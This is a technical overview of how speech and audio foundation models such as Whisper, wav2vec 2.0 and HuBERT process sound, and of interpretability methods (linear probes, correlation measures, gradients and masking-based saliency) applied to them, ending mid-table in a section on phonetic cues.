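# Interpretability and safety of speech and audio foundation models

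## How speech models turn sound into text and answers

A speech foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on a large amount of recorded speech or other audio and then reuse for many tasks. Some of these models write transcripts, some turn recordings into numerical descriptions for other programs to use, and some answer spoken questions. Reading a model's millions or billions of learned numbers (parameters) does not reveal how it works, so interpretability research tries to find out what the model computes. Safety research on speech models deals mainly with transcripts of words nobody said, spoken requests that get harmful answers, and cloned voices.

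Researchers developed most interpretability tools on text and image models. In *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models*, a tutorial for the Interspeech conference, Lentz, Chrupała and colleagues (2025) judged that speech technology had lagged behind both fields. How well the tools work on speech models depends on how those models process sound.

### From waveform to vectors

Suppose someone takes a second and a half to say "turn the lights off". A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second, and the list of measurements is called the waveform. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, works with 16,000 measurements per second, so it receives the four words as 24,000 numbers. A single number is almost useless for identifying a sound, because sounds such as "l" and "f" differ in which frequencies are strong over a few hundredths of a second.

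Whisper starts from a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compute the spectrogram. Software cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. It then measures the energy of each window in 80 frequency bands and takes the logarithm of each measurement. The bands follow the mel scale, which is finer at low pitches than at high ones, roughly like human hearing.

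Whisper always processes 30 seconds of audio at a time. It pads shorter recordings, and software splits longer ones. Two convolution layers (small filters that slide along the time axis and combine neighbouring columns) turn the spectrogram into vectors. The second layer's filters move two columns at a time, which halves the number of positions and leaves one every 20 milliseconds. Each position is called a frame, and in the largest Whisper models its vector has 1,280 numbers.

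| Stage | The 1.5-second utterance | The whole 30-second window |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 24,000 numbers | 480,000 numbers |
| Spectrogram | 150 columns | 3,000 columns |
| Encoder frames | 75 vectors | 1,500 vectors |

The utterance thus fills 75 frames, about 19 for each word. The other 1,425 frames cover padding.

### Layers, attention heads and the residual stream

The frames now pass through the encoder, the part of the model that turns sound into a sequence of informative vectors. It is a transformer, the type of network that text language models also use, and in the largest Whisper it has 32 layers. Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between frames, and a feed-forward network then processes each frame separately. Neither step overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a change and adds it:

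$$u = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h' = u + \text{FeedForward}(u)$$

Here $h$ is the set of vectors entering the layer and $h'$ is the set leaving it (the formula omits some rescaling). The residual stream is the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

Attention is split among heads, 20 per layer in the largest Whisper, which work in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors from each frame: a query, a key and a value. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, write out the calculation, given here without the term they add for the distance between frames:

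$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \tilde{h}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of frame $i$ matches the key of frame $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The head's output for frame $i$ is the average of all the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$. This lets a frame in the middle of "lights" collect information from the start of the same word, or from "turn" half a second earlier.

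Because a layer's output is a sum, a researcher can remove one head's contribution, or replace it with that head's contribution from another recording, and see whether the transcript changes. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applies several such methods from text models to Whisper. It treats the encoder's state at any layer as a table with one row per frame, or 1,500 rows of 1,280 numbers for the largest Whisper model.

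### From vectors to a transcript

Whisper's decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word from a fixed list. Decoder layers also have a residual stream, but they use two kinds of attention. Self-attention carries information from the tokens so far, and cross-attention carries information from the encoder's frames. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the current position into a score for every token on the list. The program picks a token with a high score, appends it to the transcript and repeats.

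Several control tokens come before the first word. They mark the start and specify which of 99 languages is spoken, whether to transcribe the speech or translate it into English, and whether to include timestamps. Another token indicates that there is no speech. In training, the decoder sometimes received the transcript of the preceding audio so that it could use context to resolve unclear sounds. It therefore learned which words usually follow others, as well as which words fit the sound.

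This has a drawback, which Radford and colleagues noticed early. Many transcripts on the web name the speaker, so their first models wrote plausible names that were almost always wrong. Brief extra training on transcripts without speaker names fixed this. Writing whole sentences that nobody said is a more serious error of the same general sort.

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate. It compares the output with a reference transcript by a human and counts the smallest number of changes that turn one into the other:

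$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words the person spoke. For "turn the lights off", $N$ is 4. The output "turn the light off" has one substitution and "Turn lights off" has one deletion, so each scores 25%. "Please turn the lights off now" has two insertions and scores 50%. An output with more than four insertions would score above 100%.

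"Turn the lights on" also scores 25%, although it reverses the request. The measure counts harmless differences as errors too, such as spelling out a contraction. Radford and colleagues wrote software that standardizes the text before scoring, which cut the measured error rate by up to half on several datasets. If a recording has no speech, $N$ is zero and the rate is undefined, so studies of invented transcripts need a different measure.

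### Encoders trained on unlabelled sound

Whisper learned from recordings with transcripts. An older family of models learned from sound alone, by filling in gaps. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, skip the spectrogram: seven blocks of convolutions turn the raw waveform into a vector about every 20 milliseconds. Training hides about 49% of those vectors, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. For each hidden position $t$, the transformer must pick out the right content from 101 candidates, 100 of which come from other hidden positions in the same recording. The loss it minimises is

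$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\text{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where $c_t$ is the transformer's output, $q_t$ the true content, $\tilde{q}$ runs over all the candidates, sim is the cosine similarity, and $\kappa$ is a constant (0.1). The candidates are rounded versions of the original vectors, drawn from a learned inventory of at most 102,400 codes.

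Pre-training helps when transcripts are scarce. After pre-training on 53,200 hours of unlabelled audiobooks, the larger model needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings) to reach word error rates of 4.8% on the clean test set and 8.2% on the difficult test set of LibriSpeech, a standard audiobook collection. A separate language model helped choose the words.

HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) predicts a label for each hidden frame instead of choosing among candidates. The researchers first sorted frames into 100 clusters by simple acoustic measurements and trained the model to predict the cluster number of each hidden frame. They then clustered the trained model's internal vectors into 500 groups and trained again on the new labels. The clusters need not match the sounds a linguist would list. Hsu and colleagues argue that the labels' consistency matters, not just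 their correctness, because it lets the model focus on how sounds follow one another.

To train WavLM, Chen and colleagues mixed noise or a second speaker into part of a recording and had the model predict the labels of the original, clean speech. To do this well, the model has to keep track of who the main speaker is. They also expanded the training data to 94,000 hours, including podcasts, YouTube videos and recordings from the European Parliament.

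None of these three encoders can produce text after pre-training alone. Each needs an output layer and further training for its task. Radford and colleagues saw this as a weakness because a model fine-tuned on one dataset may learn patterns that help only on that dataset.

Whisper was trained with weak supervision, which means training on transcripts that are plentiful but not always accurate. Its developers gathered 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, of which 117,000 hours covered 96 languages other than English. Another large speech recognition project of the time combined seven existing datasets for a total of 5,140 hours. Filters removed transcripts that looked like the output of other recognisers, for example those entirely in capitals or without a single comma. Whisper performed well on test sets it had never trained on. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern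 Era* (2025), an overview of the field, takes this as evidence that scale and variety can make up for careful labelling.

### Audio-language models

A speech recogniser only transcribes, so to answer spoken questions, developers used to pass its transcript to a text language model. The transcript preserved only the words. An audio-language model connects the speech and language models directly. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as an encoder, a projector and a text language model. The projector is a comparatively small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the kind of input the language model normally receives for words.

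Ultravox, from the company Fixie.ai, connects sound to a language model through a text prompt with a placeholder for the recording. According to the *Model Card for Ultravox*, software replaces the placeholder with vectors computed from the sound. Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts the projector and the encoder until the scores for the next token match those of the original text model.

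Other developers also retrain the language model. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an Alibaba model with 8.2 billion parameters that was pre-trained on general audio tasks, then trained on examples of good answers, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. According to *Voxtral* (2025), the French company Mistral first trained only the projector, then used two kinds of example in equal measure. The model learned to transcribe from examples in which it had to write down the audio segment it had just received, and to answer questions from examples in which it had to supply the text that came next.

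| Model | Encoder starts from | Text language model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen-7B | Text |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen2.5 | Text and speech |
| Voxtral Mini and Small | Whisper large-v3 | Ministral 3B, Mistral Small 3.1 | Text |
| Ultravox (version 0.6) | Whisper large-v3-turbo | Llama, Gemma or Qwen | Text |

All four took their encoder from Whisper, so findings about Whisper's encoder are at least a starting point for understanding the others, although further training may have changed their copies.

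In Mistral's last training stage, its developers ranked pairs of possible answers by replacing the audio with a transcript and using a text-based model to score them. The scores therefore cannot reflect how the person sounded, which bears on safety. Separately, a text model's safety training often holds less well for spoken requests than one would hope.

Qwen2.5-Omni also produces speech. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), a language model called the Thinker generates the text, and a second network, the Talker, produces a stream of audio codes that further networks turn into a waveform. The Talker receives both the Thinker's internal vectors and its words. The vectors help the Talker set the tone before the sentence is complete, but they mostly encode meaning, and words that sound quite different can have similar vectors. The Talker therefore needs the words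 to determine which sounds to make.

Speech output has become common in 2026. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-Gen-Preview Technical Report* (2026) covers a newer audio-generating model from the Qwen series. In September, OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-Live-1, which listens and speaks at the same time and can hand harder reasoning to other models (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Google released Gemini 3.8 Live five days later, according to Blake's *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (2026). Mistral released *Voxtral 3*, a family with separate models for transcription and for speech, in October. Across 45 languages, Mistral measured an average error rate of about 4% for its best transcriber and 15 to 16% for Whisper large-v3.

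Whisper is clearly no longer the best speech recogniser, but it is still the one whose internals researchers study. Reading or changing a model's internal vectors requires access to its parameters, and Bartlett (2026) notes in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* that Voxtral 3, unlike its predecessors, cannot be downloaded. Findings about the open models may or may not hold for the newest ones.

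### How sound differs from text

A text model's input comes from a fixed list of tokens, so a researcher can replace one token with another and know exactly what changed. Qwen2.5-Omni's list has 151,643 ordinary tokens. Hsu and colleagues point out that a model learning from raw speech has no such list of sound units to start from and doesn't know where one unit ends and the next begins. Some models convert sound into codes from a fixed set, while others use continuous vectors. Luo and colleagues warn that converting sound into codes can discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous vectors keep those cues but give an attacker more room for small, deliberate distortions.

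Speech also takes up more positions than text. "Lights" may be a single token in text, but it spreads over about 20 Whisper frames with no marked edges, so getting one vector for the word requires choosing which frames to use and how to combine them. Audio-language models shorten the sequence. Half an hour of speech would take up 90,000 positions at Whisper's rate, but Voxtral merges every four frames into one, which leaves 22,500 positions of 80 milliseconds each. In Mistral's tests, the model answered spoken questions slightly better at this setting than at the full rate, perhaps because each vector then carries about as much information as a text token. Merging eight frames raised the error rate on French by more than one percentage point.

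A recording also contains information that text mostly leaves out, because the words, the speaker's voice and mood, the room and the traffic outside all shape the same waveform. Chen and colleagues note that a general encoder has to support both speaker identification, which requires ignoring the words, and transcription, which requires ignoring the speaker. Whisper was trained to produce text, yet Glazer and colleagues could use its encoder vectors to recover a speaker's gender and accent, and whether the recording was noisy.

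This mixing makes controlled experiments difficult. Changing "turn the lights off" to "turn the lights on" in writing alters only one word, so any difference inside the model must come from that word. When someone says the two sentences aloud, the pitch, loudness and timing differ as well, and the end of "lights" changes slightly because the mouth is already preparing for the next vowel. Cutting a new word into the old recording can leave an audible seam. A synthetic voice keeps the speaker constant, but a longer or shorter word still moves every later frame, so frame 60 in one recording no longer lines up with frame 60 in the other.

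## What the layers of a speech encoder contain

If a speech encoder keeps information such as the speaker's accent, it usually does so as a pattern across many numbers. No single one of the 1,280 numbers in a Whisper frame, for example, is known to represent accent. Researchers look for these patterns with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the encoder's vectors while the encoder stays frozen.

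### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether some layer of Whisper's encoder separates men's voices from women's. The first step is to run a few thousand labelled recordings through the encoder and save that layer's output. Each recording yields one vector per frame, but the probe needs one vector per recording, so the researcher averages the frames. *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR* (2026), which deals with speech slurred by weak or poorly coordinated muscles, gives the formula for layer $l$ and a recording of $T$ frames:

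$$z^{(l)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(l)}$$

For "turn the lights off", this reduces 75 vectors to one, provided the researcher leaves out the padding. The probe then multiplies the average by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class:

$$P(z) = Wz + b$$

The result is one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the probe's guess. Training changes only $W$ and $b$. The usual loss, which Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, writes out in full, is

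$$-\sum_i \log \frac{e^{s_{i,y_i}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{i,j}}}$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the score of class $j$ for recording $i$ and $y_i$ is the right class. It is small when the right class scores far above the others.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network could work out a speaker's sex from the waveform alone, so its success would reveal little about the encoder. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs.

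Results for single words and sounds depend on which frames are used. For phones (individual speech sounds, such as the "t" in "lights"), Pasad averaged only the frames in the middle third of each one, because the edges blend into the neighbouring sounds. Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, found that the middle frame of a word preserved more about which word it was, while the average over all its frames preserved more about its meaning.

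### Controls and scores

A probe with over a thousand weights per class can memorise many of its training examples, so it should be judged only on its accuracy on new recordings, ideally from new speakers. De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, trained probes on speech from eight audiobook readers and tested them on three others. The probes chose among 37 Dutch phones, so random guessing would be right 2.7% of the time.

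Word identity can also confound a probe. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, studied African American English, in which speakers often drop the last consonant of words like "test". "Just" dominated the examples ending in "st", and a probe could have learned to recognise that word instead of the missing "t". So they capped each word at 400 examples, half with the consonant and half without, and used different speakers for training and testing. Their classifier had one hidden layer, which makes it somewhat more powerful than a linear probe. It distinguished the two pronunciations with high accuracy in both wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. When speakers dropped the last consonant of an "nt" or "nd" word, the remaining "n" still carried cues to whether the missing consonant was a "t" or a "d".

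One further control is to probe a randomly initialised model with the same architecture, to check whether the score reflects what the model learned in training. An untrained model scrambles the sound but preserves much of its information, so a probe can recover a surprising amount. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that speaker accuracy rose from layer to layer in an untrained HuBERT, perhaps because attention averages over more and more of the recording. The late layers of wav2vec 2.0 scored below this baseline.

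The other control is to shuffle the labels. If a researcher assigns "Welsh" and "Indian" to speakers by coin toss, the labels no longer depend on accent. A probe that still scores well must have memorised voices that appear in both the training and the test recordings.

Accuracy also misleads when one class is rare. If 95 of 100 clips contain speech, a probe that always answers "speech" is 95% accurate and useless. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this. Ignoring ties, it is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one:

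$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-)$$

Suppose a noise probe scores three noisy clips 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean clips 0.5 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one noisy and one clean clip, and the noisy clip scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a probe with a high AUROC still needs a well-chosen cut-off to classify clips.

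### Measuring correlation instead

Training and tuning a probe for every layer of many models takes time. Pasad compared fifteen models mainly with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which has an exact solution. It takes the encoder's vectors $X$ and a second set of vectors $Y$ that describe the property of interest. For phones, $Y$ is a list of 39 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the right phone. The method finds one direction in each space such that the projections correlate as strongly as possible:

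$$(a_1, b_1) = \arg\max_{a,b}\ \text{corr}(a^\top X,\ b^\top Y)$$

It then finds a second pair that is uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. Pasad used a version that combines the resulting correlations $\rho_i$ into a weighted average,

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

with larger weights $\alpha_i$ for directions that account for more of the data. The score lies between 0 and 1 and allows comparisons between layers, but it is not a percentage of right answers.

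Different tools can give conflicting results for the same layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two sets of vectors are arranged, without training anything. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded CKA values of at least 0.92 between speaking styles at every layer of Whisper large-v2, which makes the styles look nearly identical, yet a probe on the last layer distinguished seven styles with 83% accuracy. In Pasad's comparison, weighted CCA and linear probes were better than CKA at predicting how useful a layer would be for tasks such as transcription.

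### From sound to words in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT

Both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT receive the raw waveform, but Pasad found that their first transformer layers correlate strongly with a spectrogram. The models therefore learn features close to those engineers used to design by hand. In later layers, the vectors resemble the input less and correlate more with phones and words. The two models differ in the layers after that.

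| Information | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the first transformer layer's input | Falls, then rises again | Falls, then rises a little | Falls throughout |
| Phones | Peak in the middle, steep drop at the end | High through the last layers | Peak in the middle, slight drop |
| Word identity | Peak in the middle, steep drop at the end | Later peak, smaller drop | Rises to the last layer |

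Pasad also compared how well each layer captures a word's pronunciation, grammar and meaning. Pronunciation peaked in lower layers than grammar and meaning. The vectors for meaning recorded how often a word falls into each of 41 categories; "family", for example, is almost always a group. In the 12-layer models, grammar and meaning peaked in the same middle layers. The 24-layer models had a sharper peak for meaning, at layer 11 in wav2vec 2.0 and layer 19 in HuBERT. An untrained network showed none of these trends for phones or words, so they come from training.

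Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, tested whether the training task explains the difference. wav2vec 2.0 picks the right content from a set of candidates, while HuBERT predicts a cluster label, so they built a HuBERT that trains on wav2vec 2.0's task. They trained the standard and modified versions for HuBERT's usual two rounds. In the second round, both versions used labels taken from the first-round standard model.

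The training round made a larger difference than the task. After one round, the correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7 and fell almost to its starting level by the last layer, much as in wav2vec 2.0. After two rounds, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell far less. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as long as both rounds combined still behaved like a first-round model, so longer training does not explain the difference.

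The second round also used 500 clusters instead of 100, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of better labels from the effect of more labels. Word scores rose again in a third round that also used 500 clusters, which favours better labels as the explanation. Huo and Dunbar tested only 12-layer models, and other measures might still reveal an effect of the task.

As word information improved, the last layers' correlation with the speaker's identity dropped with each round. It stayed high through the last layers of the first-round models and wav2vec 2.0. The wav2vec 2.0 result seems to conflict with the poor speaker accuracy that Mohamed and colleagues measured in that model's late layers. However, the two teams used different trained copies of the model, and Huo and Dunbar averaged whole recordings while Mohamed and colleagues probed single frames.

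The language of the training data also affects what the layers encode. De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 831 hours of Dutch, 960 hours of English, 100,000 hours in 23 languages (4,500 of them Dutch), and 600 hours of sounds other than speech. The Dutch model represented Dutch phones and words best on most measures. The gap for phones was small, since Dutch shares many of its sounds with English and other European languages. This gap appeared only in the transformer layers. Before those layers, all the models did about equally well.

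Trained probes detected the advantage for phones more clearly than a test called ABX, which takes two examples of one phone and one of another and checks whether the matching pair is closer together. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that the Dutch-specific information occupies a small part of the space, where a trained probe can find it but it barely changes overall distances. The information is still useful for speech recognition. After further training on 78 hours of transcribed Dutch, the Dutch model had a word error rate of 10.4% on read speech, against 12.7% for the multilingual model and 21.5% for the English one. The Dutch model's lead on conversations may come partly from having been trained on conversations, unlike the other two models.

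### Speaker and speech sounds lie in separate directions

A layer can encode both the speaker's identity and the phone without the two interfering. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied older models that learn by predicting upcoming sound. They averaged all frames from each speaker and, separately, all frames of each phone, then found the directions along which each set of averages varies most. In the largest model, the similarity between each of the top 20 speaker directions and its closest phone direction averaged 0.13, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

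If the directions really are separate, deleting one set should leave the other intact. For a vector $z$ and a speaker direction $v$ of length 1, the deletion is

$$z' = z - (z^\top v)\,v$$

When Liu and colleagues deleted all 40 speaker directions, a probe's error in identifying the speaker rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while its error in identifying the phone rose only from 25.2% to 25.4%.

Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.13 is not strong evidence of separation without a comparison to untrained networks. Mohamed and colleagues found that the top speaker and phone directions lined up strongly in an untrained version of the same model. They also found clear separation in trained versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. An untrained HuBERT came fairly close to the trained model's separation in its last layers, so part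 of the effect there may come from the architecture. Within each trained model, layers with better separation tended to give more accurate phone probes.

The arrangement may be quite general. According to *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026), a model also keeps information about neighbouring sounds in separate subspaces that depend on each sound's position.

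### What probes find in Whisper

Glazer and colleagues used probes to recover speakers' traits and other properties from the 32-layer encoder of Whisper large-v3. The probes worked best in the later layers.

| Property | Training data | Test data | Best layer | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 2,000 recordings | 500 recordings | 25 | 94.6% | about 50% |
| Clean or noisy recording | LibriSpeech development sets | LibriSpeech test sets | 27 | 90.0% | about 50% |
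| Accent (four groups) | 2,400 recordings | 337 recordings | 22 | 97.0% | about 25% |
| Meaning category (pairs) | 50 synthetic words per category, split between training and test | Held-out part of the same lists | 32 | 85.6% on average | 50% |

The gender result is the most solid. The probe scored only 55.5% at the encoder's input, so the later layers make gender much easier to detect. The noise result is harder to interpret because the labels come from LibriSpeech's split into "clean" and "other" recordings. The "other" recordings include speech that is difficult for reasons besides noise, so the probe may partly detect difficulty.

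The study's accuracy figures for accent are inconsistent. The main text reports 97.0% at layer 22, but the layer-by-layer list in the appendix shows 79.0% at layer 20 and peaks at 82.5% at layer 25. A jump to 97% between those two layers would be odd, so the two sets of numbers may come from different test sets. Even the appendix figures are far above chance, but the probe could score well by recognising speakers or recording set-ups if some appear in both the training and test data.

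### Does the encoder represent meaning?

In the fourth and most surprising result, Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents meaning as well as sound. They had a synthetic voice read words from categories such as fruits, tools, countries and clothing, and trained probes to distinguish pairs of categories. Accuracy was already substantial for some pairs around layers 18 to 21, and average accuracy peaked in the last layer.

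Choi and colleagues had reached a more modest conclusion about six self-supervised models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "mind" and "mound", with pairs of synonyms. In every layer of every model, the vectors of similar-sounding words were closer together than those of synonyms. Synonyms were still closer together than random pairs. The ranking held when all the words came from one speaker, so differences between voices do not explain it.

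Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different measures. Choi and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares whole vectors, so the result mostly reflects whatever varies most. A probe can use one informative direction and ignore nearly all of the rest. Choi and colleagues warn that information may be present without affecting the distances between vectors. Pasad found meaning categories in the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, using a method that, like a probe, searches for the best directions. The same model could therefore pass Glazer's test and still place "mind" nearer to "mound" than to any synonym.

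Whisper's training on text might also contribute to the 85.6%, but it is a weak explanation. Choi and colleagues did not test Whisper, and Pasad's results show that its last layers are organised around words, which fits its training to produce text. However, when Pasad compared the similarity of spoken sentences with human judgments of their meaning, Whisper's encoder did no better than models trained on sound alone. Pasad suggests that Whisper's decoder may handle more of the meaning, or that averaging the frames may lose it.

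The word lists are a remaining concern because words in a category often sound alike. Many countries end in "-ia" or "-land", and many professions in "-er" or "-ist", so a probe could use these similarities without any access to meaning. Consistent with this, countries were the easiest category, at 91.2% on average, followed by professions. Academic subjects count against this explanation, because they share endings such as "-ology" but reached only 73.0%. Accuracy rises through the layers, but so does information about word forms, so the rise does not show whether the probe relies on meaning or sound.

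The lists are also small, with only fifty words per category, which leaves few for testing. Reported accuracies such as 96.7% and 93.3% would fit a test set of 30 words, where a single error lowers accuracy by more than three percentage points. The number of category pairs is also reported inconsistently. The main text averages over 66 pairs and the appendix mentions 47, but the 11 categories listed can form only 55.

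Choi and colleagues showed that a program can easily do well on a test of meaning without any information about what words mean. On Fluent Speech Commands, a popular test of whether a model recognises what the speaker wants, a program that only counted which words occurred scored 100%.

Whisper's last encoder layer probably holds some information about meaning, but 85.6% is not yet a good estimate of how much. A fairer test would match the categories for sound and run the same probe on an untrained encoder. Running Choi's comparison on Whisper would show whether training on text changes which words lie close together.

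### Readable information may go unused

A successful probe shows that a trait can be read from some layer, but not that the rest of the model uses it. When Glazer and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio for the speaker's gender, its answers were 87.8% accurate, compared with 94.6% for the probe on the Whisper encoder that the two models share. The gap can be much larger. Koduru and colleagues could read speaking style from the encoders of three audio-language models with 82 to 85% accuracy, but the models named it correctly only 20 to 54% of the time.

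The same caution applies to the dropped consonants that Mojarad and Tang studied. Whisper's encoder retains a trace of the missing "t", but the probe cannot show whether the decoder uses it to write the right word. To find out, a researcher has to change the vector and see whether the transcript changes. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because the vector may contain it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

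However, people can use information that the model ignores. Probes on Whisper's decoder can flag bad transcripts, for example, but the same kind of access creates a privacy problem. Koduru and colleagues point out that a voice can reveal identity, age, accent and even signs of a person's health. Anyone who obtains stored encoder vectors could train a probe for gender or accent with a few thousand labelled examples. A company that stores these vectors instead of recordings may wrongly believe that it has kept only the words.

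Deleting the speaker directions only partly hides who is speaking. Liu and colleagues, who were trying to improve phone recognition rather than privacy, also learned the directions from one group of speakers and tested them on 40 new ones. With their largest model, a probe still identified the speaker correctly in about a third of frames, compared with 2.5% by chance. Each frame covers 10 milliseconds, so a few seconds of speech may well be enough to identify the person.

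## Which parts of a recording drove the output

Feature attribution starts from the output, rather than from a layer's vectors as a probe does, and scores each part of the input by how much it influenced a particular word or answer. The scores form a saliency map, which researchers often lay over the spectrogram as a heat map. Most methods either calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input, or hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

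### Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to an input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, combine the gradients at each moment into one score:

$$G_{s,t} = \log \left\| \nabla_{x_t} \log p(a_s \mid a_{<s}, x) \right\|$$

Here $a_s$ is the token to explain, $a_{<s}$ the tokens before it, $x$ the recording and $x_t$ its spectrogram column at time $t$. The calculation takes one backward pass per token.

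Accurate scores should be high while the speaker is saying the word. On TIMIT, a collection of read American English with hand-marked timings, word boundaries derived from Whisper large-v3's gradients were off by 55 milliseconds on average. Gradients taken three quarters of the way up the encoder reduced this to 33 milliseconds, better than the 42 milliseconds from Whisper's cross-attention. However, the gradients also respond during silence, so Zeyer and colleagues had to give quiet frames less weight.

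Scoring the recording at finer time steps did not make word timing more accurate. In a version of wav2vec 2.0 built for timing words, the timing error on conversational speech was 121 milliseconds with one score every 20 milliseconds and 134 milliseconds with one score per waveform sample. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, found word boundaries no more accurately than a single gradient.

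### Hiding patches of the spectrogram

Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, but a listener usually wants to know what would happen if a sound were missing. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) tests this by masking parts of the spectrogram. It groups neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches, at three sizes, with 400 to 600 patches per second of audio. It then runs the recogniser 20,000 times. In each run, every patch has a one-in-two chance of being replaced with the recording's average energy. The recogniser saw similar gaps in training, so they should not confuse it much.

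Each run gets a score for how far the masking shifted the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

$$r = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution for the full recording and $p'$ the one for the masked recording. A patch's saliency is the average of $r$ over the runs that hid it.

Take the word "so", and suppose for simplicity that it has only three patches: the hiss of the "s", the vowel, and the pause afterwards. Four runs with invented scores might look like this:

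| Run | Hidden patches | Shift $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiss, pause | 2.0 |
| 2 | Vowel, pause | 1.0 |
| 3 | Hiss, vowel | 3.0 |
| 4 | Pause | 0.1 |

The hiss averages 2.5, the vowel 2.0 and the pause about 1.0. Hiding the pause has no effect by itself, and its score comes from the two runs that also hid something important. Over thousands of runs, an irrelevant patch scores near the average of all runs, so only scores above that average suggest that a patch matters. Hiding many patches at once can reveal pairs of cues where either one is enough to produce the output. Hiding only one of them might change nothing, so both would look unimportant.

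The real maps for "so", averaged over 143 instances, show high scores above 4,000 Hz, where the hiss of the "s" lies, and around 500 and 1,200 Hz, where the vowel lies. The maps for "no" have the same vowel peaks and another near 300 Hz, where the hum of the "n" lies.

To check such maps, Fucci and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring cells from whole recordings in steps of 5% and tracked the word error rate, which should rise quickly if the map is good. The area under the error curve was 92.5 for SPES, 71.4 for a method that masks single cells, and 65.0 for an older method that covers the spectrogram with noise except in random bubbles. The bubble method had only 1,000 runs because it is slow, but SPES still scored 75 to 80 with the same number of runs. The test favours SPES somewhat, since it deletes cells in the same way that SPES hides them.

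A map of everything that supports a word can be too broad to show why the model chose that word over a close alternative. When a speaker says "I'm tired", an Italian translation needs either "stanco" (masculine) or "stanca" (feminine), and most of the sound supports both. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) uses a method from *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) to score each region by how much masking that region changes the probability of one form relative to the other.

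### The cues recognisers use

Phoneticians know which frequencies distinguish most speech sounds, so they can compare a map with the frequencies human listeners need. In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) applied SPES to 2,191 TIMIT recordings that their recogniser had transcribed without errors. They kept the top 3% of cells in each map and checked how often they included a known cue. For vowels, the cues are formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. The first two largely determine which vowel a person hears.

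| Cue | Men | Women |
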